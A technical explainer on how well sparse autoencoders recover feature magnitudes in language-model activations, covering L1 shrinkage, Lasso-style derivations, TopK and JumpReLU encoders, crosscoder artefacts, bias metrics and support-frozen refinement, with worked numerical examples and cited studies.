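# How accurately sparse autoencoders recover feature magnitudes: L1 shrinkage, gating, TopK and JumpReLU thresholds

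## What a sparse autoencoder measures, and what an accurate magnitude would be

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few learned directions and gives each direction a number for how strongly it is present. If a direction corresponds to legal language or French text, for example, its number measures how strongly the larger network represents that property in that snapshot.

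Most checks on SAEs test the directions they learn. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) points out that the usual test measures the angle between a learned direction and a known one, and that a small angle doesn't show how the SAE behaves on actual inputs. An SAE can learn the right direction for a feature but give it the wrong magnitude. Judging the magnitude requires first defining what the correct one would be.

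### Features as directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. The model's state for one token at one layer is a list of numbers called the activation vector. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,560 entries. A single entry seldom has a clear meaning, because it tends to respond to several unrelated things.

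SAE research therefore starts from the assumption that the meaningful units are directions in the space of activation vectors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation vector as a sum of directions, each multiplied by a value:

$$x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_N d_N$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a property that the network represents, and $z_i$ is its intensity on this input. Most intensities are zero on most inputs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the assumption as a useful approximation and lists counterexamples, including features that spread over several dimensions.

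A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues showed with small trained networks that, when features are rarely active together, a network can use these almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Superposition causes interference, which makes one active feature look like slight activity in others. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses Elhage and colleagues' definition, under which two directions interfere whenever their inner product is not zero.

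Two features in two dimensions are enough to see the effect. Let $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1, and their inner product (multiply matching entries, then add) is 0.6, where perpendicular directions would give 0. Overlaps in real models are probably much smaller, but a large one keeps the arithmetic visible. Suppose feature 1 has intensity 2 and feature 2 has intensity 1:

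$$x = 2\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6,\ 0.8)$$

The obvious way to measure feature 1, projecting $x$ onto $d_1$ (taking their inner product), overestimates it. The result is 2.6, of which 2 is the true magnitude and 0.6 comes from feature 2. Projecting onto $d_2$ gives 2.2, of which 1.2 comes from feature 1. If feature 2 were absent from the input, the projection onto $d_2$ would still be 1.2.

### What the autoencoder computes

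The units of an SAE are called latents, and there are usually far more of them than the activation vector has entries. Each latent has an encoder row $e_i$, which reads the activation vector, and a decoder direction $w_i$, which writes to the reconstruction. In the standard form, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out in full, the computation has three steps:

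$$p_i = e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i \qquad\quad m_i = \sigma(p_i) \qquad\quad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i m_i w_i$$

The first gives the pre-activation $p_i$, a linear function of the input with learned offsets $b$ and $c_i$. The activation function $\sigma$ turns the pre-activation into the latent magnitude $m_i$, which is never negative. In the simplest SAEs, $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The decoder multiplies each of its directions by the corresponding magnitude and adds the results to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

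Training adjusts the weights to make the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ small over a large sample of activation vectors, while keeping most magnitudes at zero. The latents that are non-zero on an input form its support, and their number is the input's L0. Researchers usually report L0 as an average over many inputs. For SAEs that fix the number in advance, Barez and colleagues give values from 32 to 150 as common. A count has no useful gradient, so ordinary training cannot minimise L0 directly. Early SAEs instead used an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the magnitudes. This penalty also makes the magnitudes systematically too small, an effect called shrinkage.

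A feature's magnitude is also meaningful only once the length of its decoder direction is fixed, because two units along a direction of length 1 give the same vector as one unit along a direction of length 2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues hold every decoder direction at length 1. Without that constraint, training could reduce the L1 penalty by halving the magnitudes and doubling the lengths of the decoder directions, with no change in the reconstruction.

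A latent's encoder row can point in a different direction from its decoder direction, which lets the SAE cancel interference. If an SAE's two decoder directions match $d_1$ and $d_2$ exactly and its offsets are zero, the encoder row $(1, -0.75)$ gives $2.6 - 0.6 = 2.0$ for the example vector, and the row $(0, 1.25)$ gives 1.0. Both values are exact, and the same rows give exact values for every mixture of the two features.

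This works only because there are as many dimensions as features. If the plane held a third feature, the row for feature 1 would have to be perpendicular to two different directions, and only the zero vector satisfies this in two dimensions. Under superposition, some interference therefore gets into the pre-activations, and the activation function has to zero readings small enough to be noise.

SAEs also give up some precision to save computing time, according to *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Sparse coding, the older technique from which SAEs descend, finds the coefficients for each input by solving a new optimisation problem, whereas an SAE computes them in a single pass with fixed weights. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) concludes that an SAE can therefore return one set of values for an input when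 a better sparse set exists. Even with perfect decoder directions, a latent magnitude is an estimate from that single pass.

### Three standards for a magnitude

One way to define accurate magnitudes is as the non-negative values that minimize squared error when the decoder and the support (the set of active latents) are held fixed. Bal applies this standard by re-solving for the magnitudes of the active latents alone, a procedure called support-frozen refinement. Anyone can run it on any SAE, because it doesn't require knowing the true features. However, it assumes that the SAE has learned the right directions and activated the right latents.

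A stricter standard for an accurate magnitude is the true intensity $z_i$, which is known only when experimenters set it themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds artificial activation vectors from 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. For each sample, it randomly selects which features fire, draws a coefficient for each from a bell curve cut off at zero, and adds up the scaled directions. The SAE trains on these sums, and the experimenters keep the coefficients for comparison. Nobody knows the true coefficients for a language model, and where the assumption of linear features fails, a single true coefficient may not exist.

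In the two-feature example, the best-fit magnitudes match the true intensities, 2 and 1, when both latents are active, and the reconstruction has no error. Suppose instead that latent 2 stays off because the activation function removes its reading of 1.0 as noise. Only the direction $(1, 0)$ remains, and the closest point to $(2.6, 0.8)$ along it is $(2.6, 0)$. The best-fit magnitude is therefore 2.6, with a squared error of 0.64, whereas the true intensity of 2 would leave a squared error of $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1.0$. The best fit reduces the reconstruction error but overstates the intensity of feature 1, because latent 1 now includes part of the missing feature's contribution.

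The estimated magnitude can also be too low. If the second feature's direction is $(-0.6, 0.8)$ instead, the activation vector becomes $(1.4, 0.8)$. With latent 2 off, the best fit for latent 1 is now 1.4, which is 30 per cent below the true magnitude. No training penalty caused this error, so a magnitude that is too low is not by itself evidence of shrinkage.

Even a perfect reconstruction may not determine a feature's intensity. If we add a third feature along $(0, 1)$ to the original pair, the vector $(2.6, 0.8)$ can be either 2 of feature 1 plus 1 of feature 2, or 2.6 of feature 1 plus 0.8 of feature 3. Both descriptions have two active features and zero error, so squared error and L0 can't distinguish between an intensity of 2 and 2.6 for feature 1. Barez and colleagues discuss this as the problem of identifiability, where different sparse combinations from the same dictionary can produce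 the same activation vector when directions overlap heavily.

In larger synthetic tests, too, SAEs can fit the data without recovering its true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three SAE designs trained on data with 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth design recovered them almost perfectly in one of the settings. A more powerful encoder does not necessarily fix the problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested one that picks its latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution before looking for the next. It reconstructed the data better than any other design they compared but matched the planted features poorly, apparently because it fitted the interference.

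The remaining standard is the strength that matters to the network's later computation, which uses the activation vector and not the SAE. A neuron with weights $(1, -0.75)$ receives 2.0 from the example vector, exactly the intensity of feature 1. A neuron with weights $(1, 0)$ receives 2.6, including interference, and 2.6 is the relevant strength for that neuron. A third, with weights $(0, 1)$, receives 0.8, and would still receive 0.8 if feature 1 doubled. So a feature with one intensity can have different downstream strengths for different later components, and none for some.

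Measuring a latent's effect on the output takes an intervention or a gradient, because the latent's value on an input does not reveal that effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored latents on how well they capture patterns in the input and on whether they have a recognisable effect on the output, and found that the same latent rarely scores high on both. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) likewise argues for using output-side gradients to identify the latents that drive what a model writes.

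### What the numbers are for

Some applications of SAEs use only whether each latent is active. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) represent a document by each latent's highest magnitude across the document's tokens. To compare two collections of documents or to cluster documents, they then reduce each value to present or absent. Magnitude errors do no harm in these tasks unless they change a zero to a non-zero value or the reverse.

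Errors in a latent's value matter more when the value is used to rank inputs. To learn what a latent stands for, researchers commonly read the inputs on which it is strongest, as Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) do in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* for a model that handles both images and text. The order stays the same if every value of the latent is too low by the same factor, but interference varies from input to input and can change the order. If the reading is again the plain projection onto $d_1$, an input with feature 1 at intensity 2 and nothing else reads 2.0, while an input with feature 1 at 1.7 and feature 2 at 1 reads 2.3. The second input ranks higher although the first has more of feature 1, and an alarm set at 2.2 would go off only for the second.

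Alarms like this are already in use. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) trains small classifiers on latent magnitudes from two Gemma 3 models to label the topic of each token as the model writes it. It also cites a deployment at Rakuten in which SAE-based classifiers flagged personal data. A classifier trained on one SAE's values can learn to allow for a constant bias in them, but an alarm level carried over from a different SAE is not adjusted for that bias.

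Tracing an output back to its causes depends on the numbers most directly. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, draw graphs of how latents influence one another and the output on a given prompt. (Their latents belong to transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict the output of part of a network from its input.) The influence of a source latent $s$ on a target $t$ is a product,

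$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the magnitude of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. With the connections held fixed, a magnitude that is 20 per cent too low makes every influence from that latent 20 per cent too low. The shortfall moves into the graph's error nodes, which hold whatever the latents fail to reconstruct.

Current encoders all start from a linear reading and differ mainly in how they turn it into a magnitude. Barez and colleagues find that JumpReLU and TopK are the most commonly reported for models of one to ten billion parameters. JumpReLU zeroes any pre-activation below a threshold learned for each latent and passes larger ones through unchanged, while TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest pre-activations on each input. Gemma Scope 2, an open collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, uses JumpReLU. Chanin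 and Garriga-Alonso rank JumpReLU as state of the art alongside BatchTopK, which spreads the TopK budget over a batch of inputs. The SAE with an L1 penalty is now used mainly as a baseline, and Barez and colleagues warn that comparisons against it partly reflect shrinkage rather than the quality of the learned directions.

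## How the L1 penalty shrinks activations

The L1 penalty adds the sum of the latent magnitudes, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, to the squared error. A larger $\lambda$ makes the SAE sparser, but the penalty also applies to features that are present, so training can lower the total loss by shrinking their magnitudes below the true intensities.

### A single feature

Consider one feature with intensity $g$ and an SAE that has learned its direction exactly. If no other feature is active, the squared error is $(a - g)^2$, where $a$ is the latent magnitude, and the loss is

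$$L(a) = (a - g)^2 + \lambda a, \qquad a \ge 0$$

The slope of this function, $2(a - g) + \lambda$, is zero at

$$a = g - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

If $g$ is below $\lambda/2$, this value is negative. A latent magnitude can't be negative, so the best value is then zero and the feature vanishes.

The true intensity $g$ is never the best value for $a$, because lowering $a$ from $g$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ adds only $\varepsilon^2$ to the squared error but takes $\lambda\varepsilon$ off the penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give an example with $\lambda = 1$ and $g = 1$. A perfect reconstruction has a loss of 1, all from the penalty, while a magnitude of 1/2 has a loss of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75.

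With $\lambda = 0.4$, the formula subtracts 0.2 from every intensity. Features at 5, 1 and 0.3 come out at 4.8, 0.8 and 0.1, losing 4, 20 and 67 per cent of their magnitude. This also distorts the ratios between features. The feature at 1 appears eight times as strong as the feature at 0.3, when the true ratio is 3.3.

### The Lasso and overlapping directions

Statisticians call this operation soft thresholding, and it comes from the Lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), a regression method that Tibshirani published in 1996. The Lasso uses an L1 penalty to select a few relevant variables, but the penalty also shrinks their coefficients. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes SAE training as an attempt to approximate the Lasso's solution in a single pass. The paper halves the squared error in its loss,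 as many papers do, so the amount subtracted is $\lambda$ instead of $\lambda/2$.

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows where the subtraction happens in the network. A standard algorithm for the Lasso alternates between a step that reduces the squared error and a soft threshold. Starting from all zeros, its first round projects the input onto the decoder directions, subtracts $\lambda$ and sets negative values to zero. A ReLU encoder has the same form, with a learned offset in place of $-\lambda$. This offset must also keep out interference, so it can lower magnitudes even without a penalty. If the penalty counts the non-zero latents instead of summing their sizes, the same derivation leads to JumpReLU, which subtracts nothing from the values it keeps.

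A constant subtraction does the most damage to a signal that is spread thinly over many latents. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse an activation vector with two parts. One is a stable component along a single direction, such as the trace of a recurring word like "wait". The other is a random component of typical length $b$, spread over $k - 1$ perpendicular directions, which stands for all the ways of phrasing the same reasoning. They prove that the squared length that survives in the random component is on average at most

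$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, a component of length 1 along a single direction shrinks to 0.8 and keeps 64 per cent of its squared length. If the same length is spread over 100 directions, $u$ is 2 and at most about 5 per cent of the squared length remains. Over 400 directions, less than 0.01 per cent remains. These losses occur even with perfect decoder directions. Ma and colleagues present the result as motivation for their experiments, not as a model of full SAE training, which also changes the directions.

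Their proof relies on perpendicular directions, for which the Lasso can be solved separately for each latent. When directions overlap, the amount subtracted changes. For the earlier pair of features, with intensities 2 and 1 and an inner product of 0.6, the Lasso's solution at $\lambda = 0.4$ is 1.875 and 0.875. Each magnitude is too low by 0.125, compared with 0.2 if the directions were perpendicular. If the inner product is −0.6, the solution is 1.5 and 0.5, and each is too low by 0.5.

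The difference comes from what happens when both magnitudes fall together. Lowering each by $\delta$ changes the reconstruction by $\delta(d_1 + d_2)$. If the directions point partly against each other, their sum is a short vector, so the error grows slowly while the penalty falls as fast as before. The general formula for the active latents is

$$a = g - \frac{\lambda}{2}\, G^{-1}\mathbf{1}$$

where $G$ is the table of inner products between their directions and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. It holds when the Lasso has found the right support. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that the Lasso does so reliably only if the inactive directions are not too correlated with the active ones, and that SAEs for language models necessarily violate this condition because they have so many more directions than dimensions.

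### What the encoder can adjust

Unlike the Lasso, an SAE has to use the same encoder row and offset for every input, so the form of the shrinkage depends on what the encoder can change. Suppose that it reads $g$ without error but can adjust only its gain $s$, so that $a = s g$. The average loss over the inputs is

$$(1 - s)^2\, E[g^2] + \lambda s\, E[g]$$

where $E$ denotes an average. The best gain is

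$$s = 1 - \frac{\lambda\, E[g]}{2\, E[g^2]}$$

Every magnitude of the latent is now too low by the same percentage. If the intensities 0.3, 1 and 5 occur equally often and $\lambda$ is again 0.4, then $E[g]$ is 2.1, $E[g^2]$ is about 8.7 and the best gain is about 0.95.

| True intensity | Best magnitude for each input | With gain only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 (67% too low) | 0.29 (5% too low) |
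| 1 | 0.80 (20% too low) | 0.95 (5% too low) |
| 5 | 4.80 (4% too low) | 4.76 (5% too low) |

If only the gain is adjustable, weak values of the feature are almost unchanged, because strong values dominate $E[g^2]$ and keep the gain close to 1. If the offset is also adjustable, an isolated latent can perform the constant subtraction exactly by keeping its gain at 1 and lowering its offset by $\lambda/2$.

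In a real SAE, other features also contribute to a latent's response, and this interference complicates the shrinkage. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) studies how encoders handle interference by starting from a restricted encoder and freeing its offset, gain and direction one at a time. Changing the gain rescales the latent's entire response, including the interference. The best combination of gain and offset therefore depends on the interference as well as on $\lambda$, and a trained latent may show both constant and proportional shrinkage.

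How often the feature occurs doesn't affect either calculation. If the feature becomes half as common, $E[g]$ and $E[g^2]$ both halve, so the best gain stays the same.

### Decoder lengths and alternative penalties

These results assume decoder directions of length 1, the constraint that stops an SAE from escaping the penalty by lengthening them. The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal notes from the AI company's interpretability team, describes another way to close this loophole. The team leaves the lengths free and multiplies each magnitude in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction:

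$$\lambda \sum_i m_i \|w_i\|$$

Halving $m_i$ and doubling the length of $w_i$ then leaves the penalty unchanged. After training, the team divides each decoder direction by its length and multiplies the latent's encoder row and offset by that length. This gives an equivalent SAE whose decoder directions have length 1.

Weighting the penalty by $\|w_i\|$ doesn't prevent shrinkage, because the derivation for a single feature applies equally to the product $m_i \|w_i\|$. Anthropic named shrinkage as an area for improvement in this setup. The size of the effect depends on how the activations are scaled. Anthropic rescales its activation vectors to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries, and suggests $\lambda = 5$ as a default. For vectors with 2,560 entries, the average length is about 51, and the default penalty subtracts 2.5 from an isolated feature.

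One remedy is a penalty that stops growing once a latent is clearly active. The February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports a test of the function $(A/B)\tanh(Bm)$. Near zero it rises with slope $A$, like an L1 penalty, but for large $m$ it is almost flat, so it puts little pressure on strong features to shrink. The resulting SAEs had a better balance between sparsity and the language model's performance when it ran on their reconstructions, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Many more latents fired very often, some on over 10 per cent of inputs, and the team couldn't correct this by varying $A$ and $B$. The results also did not fit the simplest version of the theory that L1 training works partly because it penalises strong activations. The team dropped the approach at the time. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues describe a later Anthropic setup in which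 each latent has a learned threshold.

The adaptive Lasso, an older remedy from statistics, makes a first estimate of each coefficient and then penalises the large ones less. Chaudhry and colleagues apply this to SAEs by keeping a running average of each latent's magnitude during training and giving latents with a high average a small penalty. Their average includes the inputs on which the latent is zero, so a rare feature can receive a heavy penalty even if it is strong whenever it occurs. They also penalise squared magnitudes to make the solution more stable, which adds some shrinkage in proportion to each activation's size.

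### Predictions for a trained SAE

Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey (2024) with raising awareness of shrinkage in SAEs. Wright and Sharkey divided the squared error by the number of entries $d$ in the activation vector and called the penalty constant $c$. For a single feature, this gives

$$\frac{(a - g)^2}{d} + c\,a \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = g - \frac{c\,d}{2}$$

Their SAEs used $c = 0.002$ on activations from Pythia-70m, a small open language model with $d = 512$. The intensity of every active feature is predicted to shrink by 0.512, and any feature with an intensity below that should vanish.

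Wright and Sharkey refitted the decoder without the L1 penalty, keeping the encoder fixed, and recorded how much each latent's contribution grew. The theory predicts that all contributions grow by about the same absolute amount, so weak latents grow by a larger factor than strong ones. How often a latent fires should not affect this growth, as long as features interfere little with one another.

For the SAE on layer 5, the growth factor had a reported correlation of −0.71 with the logarithm of a latent's average strength, as predicted. The absolute increase was almost uncorrelated with strength (−0.08), which also fits a constant loss.

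Contrary to the prediction about frequency, latents that fired often grew by a larger factor, with a correlation of 0.79 between the factor and the logarithm of frequency. The correlation was still 0.65 after controlling for strength, so it cannot be explained entirely by weak latents firing more often. After controlling for frequency, the absolute increase became positively correlated with strength (0.38), which is the pattern a partly proportional loss would produce. The strengths in these correlations are the SAE's estimates rather than true intensities.

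Neither derivation for an isolated feature explains why frequent latents should shrink more. They may shrink more because they are more often active alongside other latents. Overlap between active directions can change the amount subtracted considerably. In the earlier example, an inner product of −0.6 raised it from 0.2 to 0.5. We can't tell from the correlations whether this is the cause.

### Regression dilution

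Wright and Sharkey also described a source of underestimation that occurs even without a penalty. In ordinary regression, random noise in the input variable makes the fitted slope too shallow, an effect called regression dilution or attenuation bias. According to *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), the slope is about 1 per cent too low if the true input varies ten times as much as the noise, about 10 per cent too low if it varies three times as much, and half its true value if the two vary equally. Noise in the output variable doesn't cause this bias.

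For an SAE latent, the input variable is the pre-activation and the noise is interference. Suppose that a latent has the same pre-activation on 100 inputs. On 70 of them its feature is present with intensity 1, and on the other 30 the reading comes entirely from interference. The latent must have the same magnitude $a$ on all 100. If nothing else compensates, the total squared error along its direction is

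$$70\,(a - 1)^2 + 30\,a^2$$

which is smallest at $a = 0.7$. The magnitude is 30 per cent too low wherever the feature is present, and 0.7 too high wherever it is absent. An L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.4$ would lower it further, to 0.5.

Wright and Sharkey expected dilution to affect rare features most, because accidental interference accounts for a larger share of a rare feature's apparent activations. Refitting the decoder can't correct this, because the encoder still doesn't separate the two groups of inputs. In the example, refitting would minimise the same squared error and give 0.7 again. They therefore expected no link between frequency and growth after refitting, so dilution doesn't explain the link they found.

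### Features that seem to belong to one model

In a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE used to compare two language models, shrinkage can make a feature appear to be missing from one of them. A crosscoder reads both models' activation vectors on the same text. Each latent has a single magnitude but two decoder directions, one for each model. If a latent's decoder direction has a length near zero for the base model but not for the chat model, chat training appears to have introduced the feature.

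Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many such latents are artefacts of the L1 penalty. For a latent with magnitude $m$, the penalty is proportional to

$$m\left(\|w^{\text{base}}\| + \|w^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

so it acts on the latent's contribution to each model separately. Imagine a feature that has intensity 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model whenever it occurs. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and the same squared-error loss as before, the chat contribution falls to 0.8 and the base contribution falls to zero. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end would be less prone to this. Its penalty would depend on the length of the joined direction, $\sqrt{\|w^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|w^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$, which barely changes when a small base part disappears.

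Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. They identify another artefact, in which the crosscoder represents a shared feature with two latents, one for each model. The L1 penalty is the same for this pair as for one shared latent, so it does not push training towards the shared one.

To detect both problems, they find the scaling factor that makes a latent's chat direction best fit the base model's activations, then divide it by the corresponding factor for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction error reveals complete shrinkage, because the error contains the missing base contribution.

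An L1 crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B produced 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Minder and colleagues count 2,132 of these (67 per cent) as false because their ratios were above 0.6. That number covers both artefacts, so it doesn't show how many latents shrinkage alone affected. However, the ratios for the reconstruction error reached about 0.5, which indicates substantial shrinkage.

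Their remedy is to train the crosscoder with BatchTopK, which does not penalize decoder lengths. At a similar L0 of about 100, it produced 134 latents that seemed specific to the chat model, and only one was false. Across five pairs of models, 50 to 98 per cent of such latents were false with L1, and 0 to 13 per cent with BatchTopK. The low end of the BatchTopK range is not very informative, because in two of the pairs BatchTopK found no latents specific to the fine-tuned model.

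The L1 crosscoder still captured the difference between the two Gemma models. When Minder and colleagues used all the latents to convert base activations into chat activations, both crosscoders removed 78 per cent of the difference in output near the start of a response. But decoder length identified the important latents only with BatchTopK, where the half of the candidate latents that looked most chat-specific by that measure removed 50 per cent of the difference and the other half removed 6 per cent. With L1, ranking by the corrected ratios instead identified the important latents almost as well as BatchTopK did.

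## Measuring shrinkage and correcting it after training

Researchers can't observe the true intensities of a language model's features, so they have to infer shrinkage from an SAE's reconstructions. The simplest check is the norm ratio, which is the average of $\|\hat{x}\| / \|x\|$, where $x$ is the activation vector and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. If the SAE's magnitudes are too low, the reconstruction should be shorter than the activation vector, and the norm ratio should fall below 1.

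Wright and Sharkey calculated this ratio for SAEs on the six layers of Pythia-70m. It was between 0.84 and 0.89 in layers 1 to 5, and 0.995 in layer 6. An SAE with no shrinkage can also have a ratio of 0.87, so that value doesn't necessarily mean a 13 per cent loss of magnitude.

### Why the norm ratio misleads

A reconstruction that leaves out part of its input is usually shorter than the input. In the earlier example, the vector $(2.6, 0.8)$ has length 2.72. With latent 2 off, the best reconstruction is $(2.6, 0)$, with length 2.6. The norm ratio is therefore 0.96, although no change to latent 1 would reduce the error.

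Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the general rule. If no rescaling can improve the reconstructions, then

$$E\|\hat{x}\|^2 = E\|x\|^2 - E\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

so any error makes the output shorter than the input. If the error is 24 per cent of the average squared length, 76 per cent remains. The square root of 0.76 is 0.87, which is about what Wright and Sharkey measured in several layers.

A ratio near 1 doesn't guarantee accurate magnitudes. Layer 6 of Pythia-70m had the largest squared error of the six layers. When Wright and Sharkey refitted its decoder without the L1 penalty, the error fell by 12 per cent, about as much as in any other layer.

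An SAE can have a norm ratio close to 1 and still represent feature magnitudes poorly. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* describes an SAE that passes latent values through a tanh function, which keeps them between 0 and 1, and adds random noise during training that pushes each value towards 0 or 1. On GPT-2 the norm ratio came very close to 1, with slightly higher reconstruction error and slower training. But if a latent's value is nearly always close to 0 or 1, it carries little information about how strong the feature is.

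### The relative reconstruction bias

Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead measure the relative reconstruction bias $\gamma$, the number by which to divide all reconstructions to minimise squared error:

$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'} E\left\|\frac{\hat{x}}{\gamma'} - x\right\|^2 = \frac{E\|\hat{x}\|^2}{E[\hat{x} \cdot x]}$$

Setting the slope with respect to $1/\gamma'$ to zero gives the fraction. A $\gamma$ of 0.9 means the reconstructions would fit best if they were 11 per cent longer. In the example with latent 2 off, the numerator and denominator are both $2.6^2$, so $\gamma$ is 1, which correctly indicates no shrinkage.

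An equivalent form uses only average squared lengths and the average squared error, which are easy to track during training:

$$\gamma = \frac{2\,E\|\hat{x}\|^2}{E\|\hat{x}\|^2 + E\|x\|^2 - E\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}$$

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that $\gamma$ was below 1 for SAEs with an L1 penalty, both on a one-layer language model and on Pythia-2.8B, and that it fell further as they raised $\lambda$. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) measured $\gamma$ on two small language models trained on transcripts of board games. The bias depended heavily on the game, with $\gamma$ around 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello. It was also unstable for SAEs with an L0 near zero.

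Because $\gamma$ summarises all reconstructions in one number, strong features dominate it. Take again the isolated features with intensities 5, 1 and 0.3, which an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.4$ reduces to 4.8, 0.8 and 0.1. If the three occur equally often,

$$\gamma = \frac{4.8^2 + 0.8^2 + 0.1^2}{4.8 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.3} \approx 0.95$$

The overall bias is only 5 per cent, yet the weakest feature has lost two thirds of its magnitude.

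### Re-solving for the magnitudes

Support-frozen refinement gives a separate correction for every active latent on every input. For an input with support $S$, it solves

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \ge 0} \|D_S u - (x - b)\|^2$$

where the columns of $D_S$ are the decoder directions of the active latents and $b$ is the decoder's offset. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses a standard non-negative least-squares solver and checks each answer against the conditions for an optimum. For a latent with a positive value, the remaining error must be perpendicular to its decoder direction. For a latent at zero, raising the value must not reduce the error. Refinement can therefore switch a latent off, but it can't add a new one.

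When the support and directions are right, refinement undoes shrinkage completely. For the overlapping pair with intensities 2 and 1, the Lasso gave 1.875 and 0.875, and refinement restores 2 and 1. When a latent is missing from the support, refinement can move the others away from their true intensities, as in the earlier example with latent 2 off. A rise in a single magnitude therefore doesn't prove shrinkage. An average rise over many latents and inputs is better evidence if it doesn't appear in SAEs trained without a penalty.

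Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI made this comparison in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Refinement raised feature magnitudes on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. Individual magnitudes also changed less in TopK SAEs. In both designs, refinement noticeably reduced the reconstruction error and improved the language model's next-token predictions when the model ran on the reconstructions. However, it closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK, so the ReLU SAEs must also have had worse supports or directions.

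Bal repeated the test in July 2026 on a toy network that represents 22 features in 8 dimensions. Both SAEs had 128 latents and nearly the same L0, and Bal refined their magnitudes on 5,000 new activation vectors.

| SAE | L0 | Squared error removed | Average change in magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

A rise of 22.5 per cent means the L1 magnitudes were on average about 18 per cent below their best-fit values. The TopK magnitudes did not have this bias, but almost two thirds of the TopK SAE's error still came from wrong magnitudes.

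Magnitudes can show no shrinkage on average and still improve with refinement, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. Suppose two perpendicular features each have intensity 1 and the encoder gives them magnitudes of 1.3 and 0.7. The average is right, but the squared error is $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$, and refinement removes all of it. If 1.3 and 0.7 are instead the values of one latent on two different inputs, the feature appears almost twice as strong in one input as in the other, although it is equally strong in both. The absence of average shrinkage is therefore weak evidence that any particular magnitude is accurate.

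A scale factor for each latent probably wouldn't help a TopK SAE much, because training already adjusts the length of each encoder row to reduce the squared error, and no penalty opposes this. After training converges, the remaining errors should mostly vary from input to input, as they would if they came from interference that a fixed encoder row can't cancel. Bal attributes the gain to training having followed one path towards a good solution without ever solving for the magnitudes exactly.

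These gains may not be as large in language models. Four directions span half of an eight-dimensional space, so refinement can fit much of the leftover error even if the directions are wrong. In Gemma 3 4B, 100 active latents would span only 4 per cent of the dimensions.

The toy results also differ from those of Gao and colleagues in that L1 appears to have a lower error than TopK after refinement. Bal reports average errors of 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK over three training runs. If the percentages in the table apply to these averages, refinement lowers them to about 0.0013 and 0.0037. However, L1 learned only 77 per cent of the planted directions, compared with 100 per cent for TopK, so a lower error after refinement does not prove that an SAE is better.

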